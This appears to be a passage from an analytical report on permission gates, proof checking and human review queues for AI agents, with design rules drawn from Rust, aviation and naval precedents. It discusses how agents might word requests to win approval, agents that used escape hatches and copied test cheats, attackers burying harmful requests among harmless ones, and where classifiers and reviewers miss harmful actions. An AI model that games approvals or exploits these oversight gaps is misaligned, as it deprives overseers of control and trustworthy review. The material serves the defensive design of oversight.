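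**Reviewers will miss most harmful actions that are mixed in with many routine requests.** The permission-prompt experiment supports this well, although its testers had nothing of their own at risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) names three likely causes: people trust automated output too much, repeated decisions tire them, and they eventually stop engaging with the task.

It is less certain that a shorter queue would restore their attention. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which sending people only selected cases improved detection by about 15% over having them review everything, with the same rate of false alarms. This supports the prediction only weakly, because those cases were selected for looking suspicious, whereas a proof gate selects cases that are hard to prove. As provers improve, the harmless requests that still reach reviewers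 may also be the strangest ones, which would make them harder to tell from harmful ones.

**People who need the work done will approve too much.** This prediction is weakly supported, and no study has compared reviewers who need the result with reviewers who don't. The managers who approved the Shuttle's waivers were under pressure to get the work done, and the person who answers a coding agent's permission prompt is usually the one waiting for the result. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue with permission prompts was leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

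**Agents will learn to word their requests to win approval.** This is conjecture, but plausible. If developers reward an agent for finishing tasks, and an approved request helps it finish, training will favour whatever wording gets approved, honest or not. Philipp's agent switched to a second escape hatch after its instructions ruled out the first, and Vaid's agents copied cheats that a test had accepted, but none of these agents had to persuade a person.

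### Where the analogy breaks down

A reviewer of Rust code can wait until tomorrow, but an agent that needs a decision is in the middle of a task, and the facts can change while it waits. For example, a person might approve a payment to a supplier just before the supplier's account details change. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to the exact action and to a record of the system's state, so the approval no longer counts if either changes. This prevents stale approvals but leads to more requests when conditions change quickly.

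Many software mistakes are reversible. Android's developers fixed the overflow in CrabbyAVIF before any public release, and Lean's users can withdraw a false theorem. But an agent can't recall a leaked password or, in many cases, a payment. For such actions, finding the mistake afterwards helps much less, so cases where people corrected errors later make a human fallback look safer than it is.

A Rust programmer usually wants the unsafe block to be correct, but an agent requesting an exception may be misaligned or following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. An attacker could also bury one harmful request among many harmless ones, expecting the reviewer to tire, and Turan's simulation suggests this could work. We can learn little from accidental errors in Rust and aviation about how reviewers would cope with an opponent who chooses what they see and when.

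An agent's action also rarely has anything like the module boundary that limits how much Rust code a reviewer must read. If an agent changes a price in a database, every program that reads the price may act on it. The closest equivalent to a module is a narrow set of permitted actions, like the four kinds in Moon and Varshney's framework. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that their guarantee becomes nearly worthless if the agent is allowed to run arbitrary shell commands. In one set of LeanGuard's tests, 13% of the actions it stopped used tools whose effects it couldn't model, such as general shell commands.

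A gate can also keep a complete record, which the precedents could not, because every request passes through it. A search for `any` in TypeScript code, for example, misses the values that the compiler on its own left unchecked. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose recording each AI answer, its proof and the checker's version in a ledger that nobody can rewrite, before anyone acts on the answer. This would help people find out what went wrong, though Avni and colleagues don't try to ensure that the specification or the inputs are right.

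Another advantage is an automated second reviewer, which doesn't get tired. If it stopped 89% of the harmful requests in the queue, as auto mode did with the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, only 0.55 of the five would reach the person. Human review would then reduce this only to about 0.52, because the testers caught so few of the commands that auto mode missed. But the 89% may not carry over to other work. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that it missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported, partly because some file edits never went through the classifier.

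An agent can also easily try something else when a gate refuses. Agents that learned from LeanGuard which rule they had broken later met the missing requirement for 9.1% of the refused actions, compared with 5.5% for agents that learned only that the action hadn't run. Sankar and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for a small change to make a refused action permissible, and proves that the changed action obeys the rules. It succeeded for 88 of the 252 refused actions that such a change could fix, typically in two milliseconds. Most of the changes sent a refund back to the original method of payment. The researchers ran this search on recorded refusals, so agents haven't yet used its suggestions.

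### Design rules from the precedents

**A gate could mark everything that relies on an approval.** Suppose a person lets an agent import suppliers' bank details from a spreadsheet that the gate couldn't verify. A week later, another agent proves that a payment is going to the account on file. The proof is valid, but it depends on the spreadsheet. The gate could tag the bank details, much as HOL4 tags theorems that rely on an unproved step, and show the tag whenever a later proof uses them. Someone who discovered that the spreadsheet was wrong could then find every payment it affected.

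**A gate should classify a request by its worst plausible effect.** It could follow aviation's rule for problems whose effect is unknown. If the gate can't work out which files a script will change, it should assume the script could change the most important file the script can reach. Liu Yanglet and colleagues suggest six levels of checking, from only logging actions with no outside effect to external review of those that could cause widespread harm. The agent shouldn't choose the level itself, because its request would get through more easily at a low one.

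**A company could follow the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme and require independent approval for exceptions**, at least for serious requests. The approver would be someone who isn't waiting for the agent's work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes recording every approval against a named person. This lets the company trace careless approvals, but doesn't by itself make approvers more careful.

**Approvals should expire.** Each LeanGuard confirmation works only once. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a system called Progent, which can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but needs separate approval to widen them. A gate could treat renewals of longer-lasting permissions the same way, so that a permission ends unless somebody makes a new case for it.

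**The gate should cap its queue at what reviewers can handle.** When the queue is full, the gate should refuse further requests instead of hurrying the reviewer. *Law at the Speed of AI* would respond to a flood of requests by narrowing what the agent may do or by requiring a second approver. Narrowing is safer, because a second approver adds work when reviewers are already overloaded. The cap should apply to each agent separately, or one agent could fill the queue and block the others. Aviation regulators chose not to limit the number of open problem reports, but they can take longer to review a long list than an agent can wait.

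**A gate should block some actions without exception.** In VeriWeave, a rule that denies an action always overrides one that allows it. When its developers removed this priority in a test on synthetic cases, the system wrongly allowed about 21% of them. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A gate could make the ban firmer by giving the agent no credentials for the action, so that the agent couldn't perform it even with approval.

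A company can estimate *d*, its reviewers' detection rate, by occasionally giving them a harmful request that it has made safe to approve, as Anthropic's experiment did. A hundred such tests would usually be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 17% from one of 5%.

### The case for refusing all exceptions

The simplest design has no fallback queue. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), the gate can only allow or deny an action. Moon and Varshney's framework also rejects every action outside its policy. Under the model, the argument for this design is that when reviewers catch 5% to 17% of harmful actions, a human fallback lets through most of the harm that the gate would have stopped.

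Removing the fallback also blocks useful work. In the starting case, with *d* at 17%, it stops another 4.15 harmful actions and blocks 495 harmless ones, assuming that the reviewer would have approved all the harmless ones. This is worthwhile if the average harmful action does more than about 119 times as much damage as a harmless one does good. That may well be true of leaking a customer database, but not of deleting the wrong draft. If better proving cuts the queue to 100, the ratio falls to about 23. Better proving may not make human review any safer, but it greatly reduces the useful work lost by refusing everything in the queue.

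In LeanGuard's tests, the amount of legitimate work lost by refusing exceptions varied widely. In one set of tests, LeanGuard let agents read data but not change anything. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but agents completed only 12.5% of their legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%. Nearly all the loss came from tasks that required a change. In telecoms, where few legitimate tasks required one, completion stayed at about 75% while successful attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. On the separate customer-service tasks, where agents could make changes after confirmation, completion fell only from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Refusing exceptions therefore blocks few legitimate tasks when the rules already provide for the work people need to do, including any approvals the rules require.

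The main practical objection to a gate without a human fallback is that people may turn it off if it refuses too much, as some Claude Code users already do with permission checks. The gate protects nobody if its users can switch to an agent without one. It works best where someone other than the user controls the agent's access, as in a bank's payment system.

A company can also refuse the action now and consider changing the rules later. If the gate keeps blocking a harmless kind of report, someone can propose a rule that permits it, test the rule on past requests, and have it reviewed by people who aren't waiting for the result. This replaces a hurried decision about one action with something more like a code review, where the precedents are more relevant. But a mistake in a rule can do more harm than wrongly approving one action, because a rule that is too broad lets through every similar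 action from then on, each with a valid proof.
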